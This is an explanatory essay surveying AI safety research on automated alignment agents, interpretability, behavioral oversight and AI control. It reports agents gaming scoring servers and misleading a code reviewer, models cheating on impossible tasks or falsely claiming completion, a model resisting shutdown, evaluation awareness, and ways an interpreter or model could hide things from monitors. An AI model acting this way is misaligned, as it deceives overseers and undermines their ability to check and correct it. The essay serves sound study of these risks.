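Some of the best evidence that AI labor can speed up safety research comes from a problem in behavioral oversight. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a problem studied earlier by Burns and colleagues, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weaker model had about 0.5 billion weights and the stronger one about 4 billion. Both predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The agents chose their own ideas, ran their own experiments and shared findings on a forum, and a server sent them scores showing how much of the performance gap each method recovered.

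Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best one recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the researchers only tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts and keep whichever scored best on the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned their test set into a validation set, so 0.97 is probably too high.

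Results on other tasks give a better idea of what the agents had found. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse at coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, but the improvement of half a percentage point was too small to distinguish from noise. The idea was not the agents' best, having scored 0.78 in the original experiment, and the researchers suspect that their way of asking Sonnet 4 for its judgments was too crude. Nobody has yet shown that the agents' methods work on large models, though one failed trial doesn't rule out methods of this kind.

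The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right and ignored the weak supervisor. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing a single prediction, resubmitting the whole set and checking whether the score went up. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries, but they had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block the old ones.

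*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested a stricter setup on ten known problems, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each problem, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to find a way to train a small open model to misbehave less without losing much ability. The agents never saw the test questions. They had to describe each method in writing before seeing its score, and another copy of Opus 4.8 had to approve the code before training began.

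The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model answered honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method had achieved half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these scores across three to five tests, so a method that made no improvement on one test scored zero overall. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting a quirk of one test.

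The agents' best methods reduced all ten problems, including on tests they hadn't been told about. The methods also mostly worked in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers worked on, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so an agent can be worth using even if it is no better than a person.

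Their last experiment is closest to the situation that matters, a weaker model helping to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. With about 2,400 examples, it brought that version to 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive for so little data, though the early version had already had some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing directly for the audit score, so 65% may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere. The capability gap was also tiny, with the two models scoring 156 and 158 on a capability index.

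Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent reran the same method to try to get a better score by chance. A few agents tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The true rate could be higher, because Opus 4.8 itself judged which suspicious cases were cheating, and it may have missed kinds of cheating that another copy of it would come up with.

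In both studies, the agents could make progress because people had already built a test that scored each attempt. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have nothing to work toward if a problem is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test. Some problems may also appear only when a model works alone for days, so each experiment would take much longer than the half hour of training in this study. Alignment could then keep progressing but fall behind capabilities.

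### AI systems as interpreters

Interpretability researchers have used AI systems for years to label neurons and features, because there are far too many to label by hand. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic was also trying to automate how it traces circuits, the groups of features that work together to produce a behavior. The company had found only a small number of circuits by hand and expected there to be millions.

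Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is building what it calls oversight assistants, specialized AI systems that help people understand other AI systems. In 2024 it released AI-written descriptions of every neuron in a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, along with a tool that finds groups of related neurons behind an answer. In one demonstration, the model had answered that 9.8 was smaller than 9.11. The tool identified neurons associated with Bible verses, where 9:11 does come after 9:8. Switching off these neurons corrected the answer.

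This is a good example of how AI interpreters should work. The tool saved people from reading through the model's roughly 460,000 neurons. They could then test the tool's explanation with one simple experiment, and they already knew that 9.8 is larger.

Checking is much harder when nobody has a particular mistake to explain. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles, the positive and negative directions of its neurons. A person who spent five minutes checking each pole's label would need about 137 working years to check them all. The same person could check 10,000 random labels in about five months and get a good estimate of how often the interpreter makes ordinary mistakes. But if the interpreter had deliberately mislabeled ten poles to hide something, the sample would have only about a 3% chance of including any of them.

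Another AI system can check the labels faster, but it may miss that a neuron also responds to a rare kind of input. It may also share the interpreter's blind spots if both models come from the same family.

### Judging the result and judging the process

Interpretability at scale depends on oversight, because somebody has to check the AI systems doing the interpreting. Once those systems are more capable than the people checking them, people can't judge their reports either. Overseers might then want evidence from inside those systems before trusting their reports about other models.

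Oversight can in turn depend on interpretability. One of the methods that the agents found in April improved a form of behavioral oversight by using the strong model's activations, and it recovered 0.93 of the performance gap. It used a probe to search those activations, without labels, for a direction that tracked which answer was better. It then gave more weight to training examples on which the probe and the weak supervisor agreed.

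Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a result and judging the process that produced it. A reader can judge a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by considering its authors' reputation and how carefully other experts reviewed it. Most real judgments combine the two. For example, a manager's code review might catch every accidental bug but miss one an employee hid on purpose. The review is still good enough if the manager has strong evidence that the employee isn't trying to hide anything.

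The encryption company could use this combination too. Its cryptographers can't follow the whole proof, but they might learn enough about the model to rule out sabotage and then rely on tests that catch honest mistakes.

Interpretability is an obvious source of evidence about the process. In Carlsmith's extreme case, overseers have a tool that reveals what an AI system is trying to do, so they can be confident it is trying to do a task well even when they can't judge the result. Behavior also provides such evidence. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives them some idea of how far to trust it on level 3.

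Carlsmith thinks experiments like this can be extremely powerful, even without much ability to look inside the model, as long as the model isn't scheming. People could then check AI interpreters without having solved interpretability first. But a scheming model can do well on level 2 because it knows people will check, and behave differently on level 3. Carlsmith adds that a model able to control its own internal states might also mislead interpretability tools.

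### Small steps from one model to the next

People might avoid the circular dependence by starting with a model they can still check and moving forward gradually:

1. The model does interpretability research that people can test, such as finding flaws that they have planted in other models.
2. People use the resulting tools, together with behavioral tests, to examine a slightly more capable model.
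3. If that model passes, it takes over more of the research and builds better tools.
4. People and both models use the better tools to examine the next model.

The process resembles nested oversight, except that each step also uses evidence from inside the next model. It needs a trustworthy starting point, but neither approach has to be finished at the start.

Carlsmith proposes a version for alignment research as a whole. He wants to automate the parts that people can test by experiment and use the automated labor to improve methods for evaluating the rest, including interpretability and scalable oversight. He aims for AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He thinks this is easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, and that such systems could then help align one.

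*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026), argues that a plan of this kind could fail even if none of the models is scheming. Its main concern is judgments that have no clear standard and that people often get wrong, such as how much can be inferred about a new model from a successful test on planted flaws, or how to combine hundreds of such results into one estimate of risk.

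Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make mistakes on these judgments that are harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Current models are also not always honest about difficult work. They cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples.

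Mistakes in combining evidence can be just as serious. Suppose people initially put the chance that the next model is scheming at 20%. An AI research team then produces ten reassuring papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. But if all ten depend on the same untested assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, in which case the chance falls only to about 11%. Treating them as independent would then understate the risk by a factor of more than 400, even if every paper were correct.

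Combining interpretability with behavioral oversight also helps less if copies of one AI system write the behavioral tests, label the neurons and summarize both sets of results, because the two checks are then more likely to fail together. Using a different developer's models for the interpretability work, or older models that people have studied for longer, would probably restore some of the benefit, though older models may not be good enough at the job.

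Bowkis and colleagues make an argument about what could go wrong but don't estimate how likely it is. In April, researchers caught tricks they had not predicted, but they had correct answers to check against. Carlsmith agrees that research is harder to evaluate when nobody can test it by experiment. He is more hopeful because he expects automated experiments to improve the evaluation methods, for example by measuring how often human reviewers miss planted errors. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest a way to reduce how much people have to read. An AI system would condense a large body of research into a few new results, and its score would depend on how well another system could predict the original conclusions from them. People could then check those few results carefully.

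They would need enough time to do this at every step. If the six months of human work in the earlier example had to cover six generations of models, people would have one month to decide whether to trust each one. In 2025 Amodei proposed gaining time through export controls on chips to China. He thought the controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Anthropic now thinks that policymakers may also need to target the pace of AI development directly, because automated AI research could make progress too fast for safety measures to keep up. It has promised to publish a proposal by January 15, 2027, or explain why it decided not to.

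## What researchers bet on, and why

Researchers have to choose what to work on before anyone knows how far costs will fall or when superhuman systems will arrive. Several of the best-known people in both the interpretability and behavioral oversight camps would use both kinds of evidence. They disagree about which problem will make today's methods fail first and how much time is left to deal with it.

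### Gao's bet on full understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's 2024 work on autoencoders for GPT-4, still wants to understand neural networks completely. He explains why in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI's team.

Gao's first reason is an analogy with debugging. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values as the program runs, but each value reveals little, and together they can mislead her. A debugger shows her the program's state directly, and she often discovers that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks that understanding a model's mechanism would help in the same way, especially when two explanations predict the same behavior, as they may with a scheming model.

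Gao's second reason is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably look very different from current models, and developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. He compares them to someone who fixes broken software by switching settings until it runs again.

As evidence of progress, he compares his team's work with a well-known 2022 study of how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit it found had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels, and the study didn't try to explain the MLPs. Gao and his colleagues now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

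They also use a slightly stricter test. To show that nothing outside the circuit matters, they replace everything outside it with its average value over all the training text. The older study averaged over examples of the task, which can leave useful information in place, such as the fact that the sentence contains two names.

The comparison is somewhat tilted toward the new method, because Gao's team trained new models to have simple circuits, while the 2022 study analyzed GPT-2 Small as it was. Gao also accepts that the method can't scale to frontier models. He hopes to build a fully understood model as good as GPT-1, learn which patterns recur inside it, and use them to make an interpretable GPT-2 easier to build. He is betting that lessons from small models will make large ones less work to understand.

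A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that "full understanding" is a coherent goal. No one can keep every detail of a large model in mind. Even to answer a single question, a researcher has to rule out structure elsewhere in the model that would change the answer. If good but incomplete evidence is enough, it isn't clear how the ambitious program differs from less ambitious ones. Even that evidence is hard to get, because when researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts sometimes compensate, which makes the first part look unimportant.

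Gao doesn't claim to have a watertight definition, but he thinks the field can make progress by using harder and harder tests. One of them, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter, then measures how much the model's performance drops. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers have devised. Gao takes this to mean that there is plenty of room to measure improvement, though a skeptic could just as easily take it as a sign that the goal is far away. He grants that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefits justify trying.

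### Goodfire, and why Cammarata changed his mind

Gao's optimism depends mostly on the value of full understanding. In *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, argues more directly that the work is feasible. Biologists have made great progress with imperfect measurements, while interpretability researchers can record anything inside a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Methods that need no labels can use more computing power as it becomes available, and AI agents can do much of the tedious work. Ho guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world were doing interpretability research full time, so the field may not have found even the easy improvements yet.

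Ho is also unusually hopeful about unfamiliar concepts. Goodfire found that it could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Biologists already know the tree, so they could check the result. Ho hopes researchers will next extract principles that biologists don't know. Laboratory experiments could test many of these, which makes biology a much better place to try this than cryptography.

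He agrees with Amodei that interpretability is in a race with model intelligence. He believes interpretability can win but says success isn't guaranteed. Goodfire's long-term aim is what it calls intentional design, in which developers decide what a model learns instead of training it and hoping for the best. The company says it isn't attached to any one technique, so the disappointing results with sparse autoencoders don't refute its bet.

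One of Ho's main examples also shows the weak point in his case. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users extravagantly. OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was off, and Ho thinks good interpretability tools could have turned that impression into a specific finding. The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts draws the opposite lesson in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He says people detected the flattery from the model's behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody traced it to a circuit. Potts could be right about what the tools have done and Ho about what they might do. Goodfire also has a commercial reason for optimism, since investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'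 Says the Researcher*.

Nick Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, once came away from interpretability pessimistic about its future. According to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he changed his mind when he came to blame the earlier failures on primitive tools, on models that were too small or too badly designed to learn well, and on a mistaken idea of what to look for. He used to expect each neuron to stand for a noun, such as "car". He now asks what a neuron lets through to the rest of the network and what it keeps out.

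The newsletter illustrates this with a hypothetical neuron that fires for red sports cars, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships. These seem unrelated until someone notices that Italy produces all of them. To find explanations like this, Cammarata asks himself how he would describe a neuron if he couldn't list any nouns.

Cammarata concludes from his findings about neurons that researchers can study networks by ordinary scientific methods. thezvi also quotes his bolder suggestion that this might be most of what interpretability needs. Much of the excitement was about that suggestion, which Cammarata says is speculative and which doesn't follow from the rest of his case. An observer quoted by thezvi noticed that OpenAI employees outside the field were ecstatic, while interpretability researchers, including Gao, thought the essay was fine. Gao's reaction is informative because he shares Cammarata's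 goal.

Nanda was less moved because his doubts are about completeness. His position would hardly change if researchers could label 97% of neurons instead of 70%, since they still couldn't be sure that harmless neurons never combine into something dangerous.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that superhuman AI is likely to be catastrophic, answered the essay with a parable and didn't accept its conclusions, according to IBTimes UK. thezvi thinks that it lowered his estimate of the danger slightly. His well-known 2022 list of reasons for pessimism suggests why it didn't do more. Three of the points are relevant here:

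- Developers who train a model not to have the bad thoughts they can read are also training it to have thoughts they can't read.
- An AI system does not think the way people do.
- People can't tell by inspecting an AGI's output whether its consequences will be good.

The first two points count against interpretability and the third against behavioral oversight. Cammarata's work mainly addresses the second by suggesting that a network's concepts are less strange than they look. It does little about the first, because a better map of those concepts would give developers more thoughts to train against. They could choose not to, or at least use the map only to compare training methods, which should teach models to hide their thoughts more slowly than training against those thoughts directly would. But a company under pressure to ship a model might not be so careful.

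### Leike's bet on a trusted researcher

In 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which set out to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Leike's plan doesn't require anyone to understand a superhuman model. The team later collapsed, but Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is still pursuing much the same idea, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026).

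He doesn't think anyone is ready to align systems smarter than people. He wants to start with a problem he calls "much easier", building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. The plan includes AI-assisted evaluation because people have to judge the model's research before they can hand the work over. This assistance therefore only has to keep human judgment reliable for models up to about human level. The trusted model would then work on the rest of the problem.

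Leike is betting that AI help can make up for a modest capability gap, and that a trustworthy automated researcher will exist before anyone needs to oversee a much larger one. He is encouraged because he thinks frontier models have become more aligned with each generation. In January 2026 he conceded that the field was still doing alignment "on easy mode", because the models weren't really superhuman yet.

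Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks this trend is very little evidence about future systems that are much more capable and independent. He also worries that if a model overrates its own research and is good at making it sound right, people could trust the research too much even though the model never tried to deceive them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research adds that reinforcement learning gives models a reason not to point out problems in their own work, because doing so would lower their reward.

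Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems in its work that the model hadn't mentioned but identified immediately when asked about them. This somewhat supports Leike's position, since a second model assigned to find flaws might catch what the first one leaves out. But the second model might have the same blind spots, especially if the first one helped to train it. The article compares this risk to the game of telephone, in which "check your work carefully" could turn into "make your work look carefully checked" after a few generations of models.

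### Shlegeris's objections

Buck Shlegeris would rather not depend on having a trustworthy model. He works on AI control, the study of how to stop an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to. In 2025 he wrote that the emphasis on interpretability as a safety strategy had dismayed him for several years. He pointed out that finding a deceptive model is only one of the things people may need to do.

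Another is to convince somebody else. Suppose the encryption company's researchers see a feature labeled "concealment" activate while the model writes its proof. They may be alarmed, but a manager who wants to sell the cipher can reply that ciphers are supposed to conceal things. A recording of the model planting a working backdoor in a test would be much harder to explain away. Shlegeris is somewhat skeptical that evidence from a model's internals can persuade people in this situation.

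The third task is to use a model safely after finding out that it is scheming. A company might keep using the model because it needs the help or because its competitors won't wait. It would then have to limit what the model can do and check its work. Interpretability doesn't obviously help much with either.

Shlegeris is just as wary of monitoring the chain of thought, the most convenient kind of behavioral oversight. More than a year before GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that it was reasonably likely to fail on the systems people would most want to control, because those systems might reason in a form nobody can read. Redwood had therefore mostly assumed in its control research that such monitoring would be unavailable. That assumption has looked more sensible since Astra's release.

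One answer to Shlegeris is that outputs may be less revealing in real products than in research. AI companies work hard to make a model sound friendly, which puts far more pressure on its words than on its activations. A test model that admits its hidden goal when asked may therefore be a poor guide to a commercial one. Control researchers accept this and try not to rely on a model's honesty, preferring to rely on what it can't do, such as reach a server it has no access to. But a more capable model can do more, so these limits are likely to hold better for the first powerful systems than for superintelligent ones.

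Interpretability can sometimes help persuade people by producing evidence that anyone can read. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, its rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0% to roughly 8%, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A manager could read transcripts of this behavior without understanding activations, but could still ask whether the researchers had caused it by interfering with the model.

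### Ségerie and Potts on doing without interpretability

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie argued more broadly that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they can probably do it better without it. He was replying to Nanda's published list of 20 ways interpretability might make AI safer. Ségerie admitted that he had erred toward making his claims too strong.

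Ségerie goes through the proposed uses of interpretability one at a time. One is to predict what future models will do. He objects that interpretability tends to explain discoveries after others have made them. For example, researchers noticed grokking, in which a model suddenly starts to generalize long after memorizing its training data, by measuring performance, and only later worked out the mechanism.

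Another approach is to list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones. But it isn't clear what makes a feature dangerous. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may only mean that the model can recognize a gun. Ségerie thinks that danger comes from broader abilities, such as hacking or flattery, and from how the parts work together. He also stresses the difficulty of the 2022 study that Gao uses to measure progress. Understanding its circuit takes a three-hour video, and the study explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" but not why it considered those two names.

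A third use, and the most relevant here, is catching deception. Ségerie cites Evan Hubinger's point that a deceptive model doesn't have to be thinking about deception when researchers look. Just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, but it could still take the chance when one came. Ségerie prefers adversarial attacks, consistency checks and small models deliberately trained to deceive. He expected that if Google DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a model, the company would most likely have found it by ordinary prompting.

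Some later work fits this prediction. In July 2025, Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin how his team at Google DeepMind had investigated a model that resisted being shut down. They started with the simplest method, reading its chain of thought. The model had reasoned that it couldn't finish its math problems if it was shut down, or that stopping the shutdown might be the real task. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing, the resistance fell to zero. They had planned to use interpretability tools if necessary, but never needed them.

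The evidence on evaluation awareness counts against Ségerie's claim, because Anthropic's tools detected suspicions of being tested that the models hadn't written down. Nobody had a result like this in 2023. His claim still seems right about many uses, but it is too strong for models that don't write down relevant reasoning.

Ségerie also warned that interpretability could be harmful because it might help developers build more capable models. Some of the best support for this comes from Potts, who praises interpretability for improving AI systems. His examples include new model designs inspired by the discovery of induction heads (parts of a model that continue repeated patterns).

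Potts calls interpretability one of his favorite research areas, but he writes that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely for now on large teams of people and AI systems that probe its behavior for weaknesses. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioral tests to start failing as the stakes rise and models have more reason to defeat them. This division of effort is sensible if there is enough time for the long-term work, but if superhuman systems arrive in a year or two, the tests may fail before that work produces usable results.

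### Nanda's doubts about both approaches

Nanda used to believe the main argument for interpretability, that a deceptive model can fake its answers much more easily than its thoughts, and he still finds it simple and compelling. But soon after Amodei's essay came out in 2025, he called the argument an "isolated demand for rigor", because people who make it reject behavioral methods that a clever model might get past, but don't ask whether interpretability would do any better.

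He thinks it wouldn't, even if models couldn't hide their thoughts on purpose. The tools make errors, and no amount of searching proves there is nothing left to find. A convincing result can also have more than one explanation. In the interview with Wiblin, he describes a study in which researchers edited a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. When they asked how to get there, the model gave directions to Rome, so the researchers seemed to have changed what it knew. But later work found that if someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model also said Rome. The edit had apparently drowned out the old fact without replacing it.

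Nanda also thinks people underrate behavioral methods. Overseers could edit a model's notes so that it believes it has already ruled out a test. They could question many copies of the model without letting them coordinate, and look for inconsistencies. They could train false beliefs into the model, or offer it what looks like a safe chance to misbehave.

None of this makes him confident about superintelligence. He doubts anyone can reason well about how a system far smarter than they are would evade their plans. He sees three options: not building such a system, having earlier AI systems find better methods, or deploying it without fully reliable safeguards and hoping it goes well.

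Defenders of interpretability can reply that better tools might distinguish two models that give identical answers, which better judges could never do. Nanda answers that interpretability's own problems look no easier to solve. He makes an exception for research by large numbers of AI systems, whose effects he doesn't feel able to predict. Still, he suspects that their labor should go to oversight and control before interpretability.

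Nanda advises combining several imperfect safeguards that have different weaknesses. He told Wiblin that he used to think interpretability had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now thinks it has a high chance of being a medium big deal. According to Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a real help alongside other methods.

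Taken literally, these numbers mean that the tool would catch a given concept 81% of the time in a single check. Repeating the check would help with concepts it sometimes misses, but not with the 10% it can't detect at all, so the chance of catching the concept could never rise above 90%. Other methods have to cover the remaining 10%, which is why he wants them.

### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

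By late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had given up on fully reverse-engineering models and adopted an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team first chooses a goal that would help AGI go well, such as ensuring that future models don't behave differently when they recognize a test. It then finds a task on current models that measures progress toward that goal, such as suppressing evaluation awareness in a model that already has it, and tries the simplest methods first. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team aims for them to spend only about two weeks on this before looking for a task that could show whether they have learned anything.

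In the team's main example, the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, sparse autoencoders did no better than subtracting a single direction, despite all the effort that had gone into them.

Much of the change came from regret about those autoencoders. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on them and mostly measured how accurately they reconstructed activations. The scores improved, but nobody could say how a lower error affected anything the team wanted to do. The team says it learned far more once it tried the autoencoders on practical tasks.

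Google DeepMind also points to changes in the models, which now scheme, cheat and recognize tests often enough for researchers to study these behaviors directly. Models also work over many steps with outside tools, which makes them harder to reverse-engineer. Google DeepMind sees no sign that models designed to be readable will become cheap enough to compete at the frontier, which directly challenges Gao's plan. It wants its research to be useful within about ten years, with extra weight on the possibility that AGI is only two to five years away.

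The main reply is that pragmatic methods give up the depth the hardest cases need. Suppose the encryption company has a probe for concealment and keeps whichever training method makes the probe fire least. The resulting model may be honest, or it may conceal things in a way the probe doesn't detect. A team that understood the mechanism would have a better chance of telling which. One commenter on Gao's essay argued that all such methods work only for a limited time, because using a signal to improve a model encourages the model to hide it. Another imagined an AI that encrypts its thoughts, which would leave simple methods with nothing to find. Gao himself thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely stop working at some point.

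Google DeepMind agrees that a task can mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model thinks "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of such thoughts but miss real strategic deception. The team tries to catch such problems by repeatedly asking how a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal. It also wants ambitious research to continue as one bet among several, but thinks an additional researcher would usually do more good on practical problems.

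The two sides are closer than their labels suggest, since both want research to be tested against something measurable. Gao counts it as progress when a small model's circuit passes a stricter test of faithfulness, while Google DeepMind wants evidence that the circuit helps someone with a practical task. If Gao is right, requiring practical results early would end work that needs ten years to mature. But the encryption company could be no better at catching a lie after ten years of better circuits if Google DeepMind is right.

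### What Christiano thinks anyone can count on

Paul Christiano doubts that researchers have ten years. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thinks the odds of a takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He calls any such number a subjective opinion, since nobody has a model that could produce one. On a podcast the same month, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the current path (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

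He describes the current fixes as "promising but partial". He says training produces models that pursue high scores and will increasingly cheat or lie to get them, and that penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Wiblin, who introduces the recording of Christiano's lectures, sums up his view as being that nobody can yet rely on any of the available fixes.

Christiano helped invent training from human feedback, so his doubts about it carry some weight. He told reporters in October that it is extremely difficult to scale and "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. He expects people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime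 soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) notes that AI systems can obscure what they are doing, which makes this harder.

He is no more confident in his own alternative. The Alignment Research Center, which he runs, is working on a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail completely. He puts the backup's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

Christiano can't count on either approach being ready, so he thinks developers should probably slow down now while they improve their security and their ability to judge risks. He worries that current risk assessments might not detect when things start to go wrong, and that slowing down later would have serious drawbacks. If a company paused while holding a very powerful model and someone stole it, the pause would have achieved little, and the thief might be less careful.

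thezvi takes Christiano's warning seriously but expects many people to reject one step in it, the claim that an incident like the Hugging Face attack could snowball out of control if much more capable models were involved. He lists several ways in which it might not. The AI might take its reward and lose interest in further control, or decide that the risks were too great, or people might notice in time. Someone who finds these outcomes likely has less reason to want a slowdown and more reason to keep improving the methods at hand.

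The table sets these positions against the questions behind them. A blank cell means that the statements described above don't give a clear answer.

| | Cost of interpretability | Capability gap | Written reasoning | Unfamiliar concepts | Adversarial models | Time and automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | Lessons from small models should lower it | | | | Full understanding could separate models that behave alike | Expects much more progress in the next few years |
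| Goodfire | Computing power and AI agents can cover it | | Hard to verify without looking inside | People can learn new science from them | Hard to monitor without looking inside | Interpretability can win the race, but may not |
| Cammarata | Falls as the map fills in | | | Odd groupings make sense once researchers see how they grew | A full map should reveal what deception is made of | Success may be near, which he calls speculative |
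| Leike | | AI help lets people judge harder work | | | | Build a trusted automated researcher first |
| Shlegeris | | | Reasonably likely to fail when most needed | | Assume the worst and rely on what the model can't do | |
| Ségerie | Checking every combination is intractable | | | A possible obstacle | Prompting, attacks and prevention look more workable | Automating interpretability could be harmful |
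| Potts | Better theories should make models understandable | | | | Behavioral tests will eventually start to fail | Behavioral tests now, interpretability later |
| Nanda | Complete understanding is probably out of reach | No method is highly reliable against superintelligence | Very useful but fragile | | Combine several imperfect checks | Automated research could change everything |
| Yudkowsky | | People can't judge an AGI's outputs by inspecting them | | AI does not think as people do | Training against readable thoughts hides them | |
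| Christiano | | Human feedback will probably break down | | A trained readout may repeat what people believe | Penalizing cheating can teach subtler cheating | Superintelligence could come within a year, so slow down |
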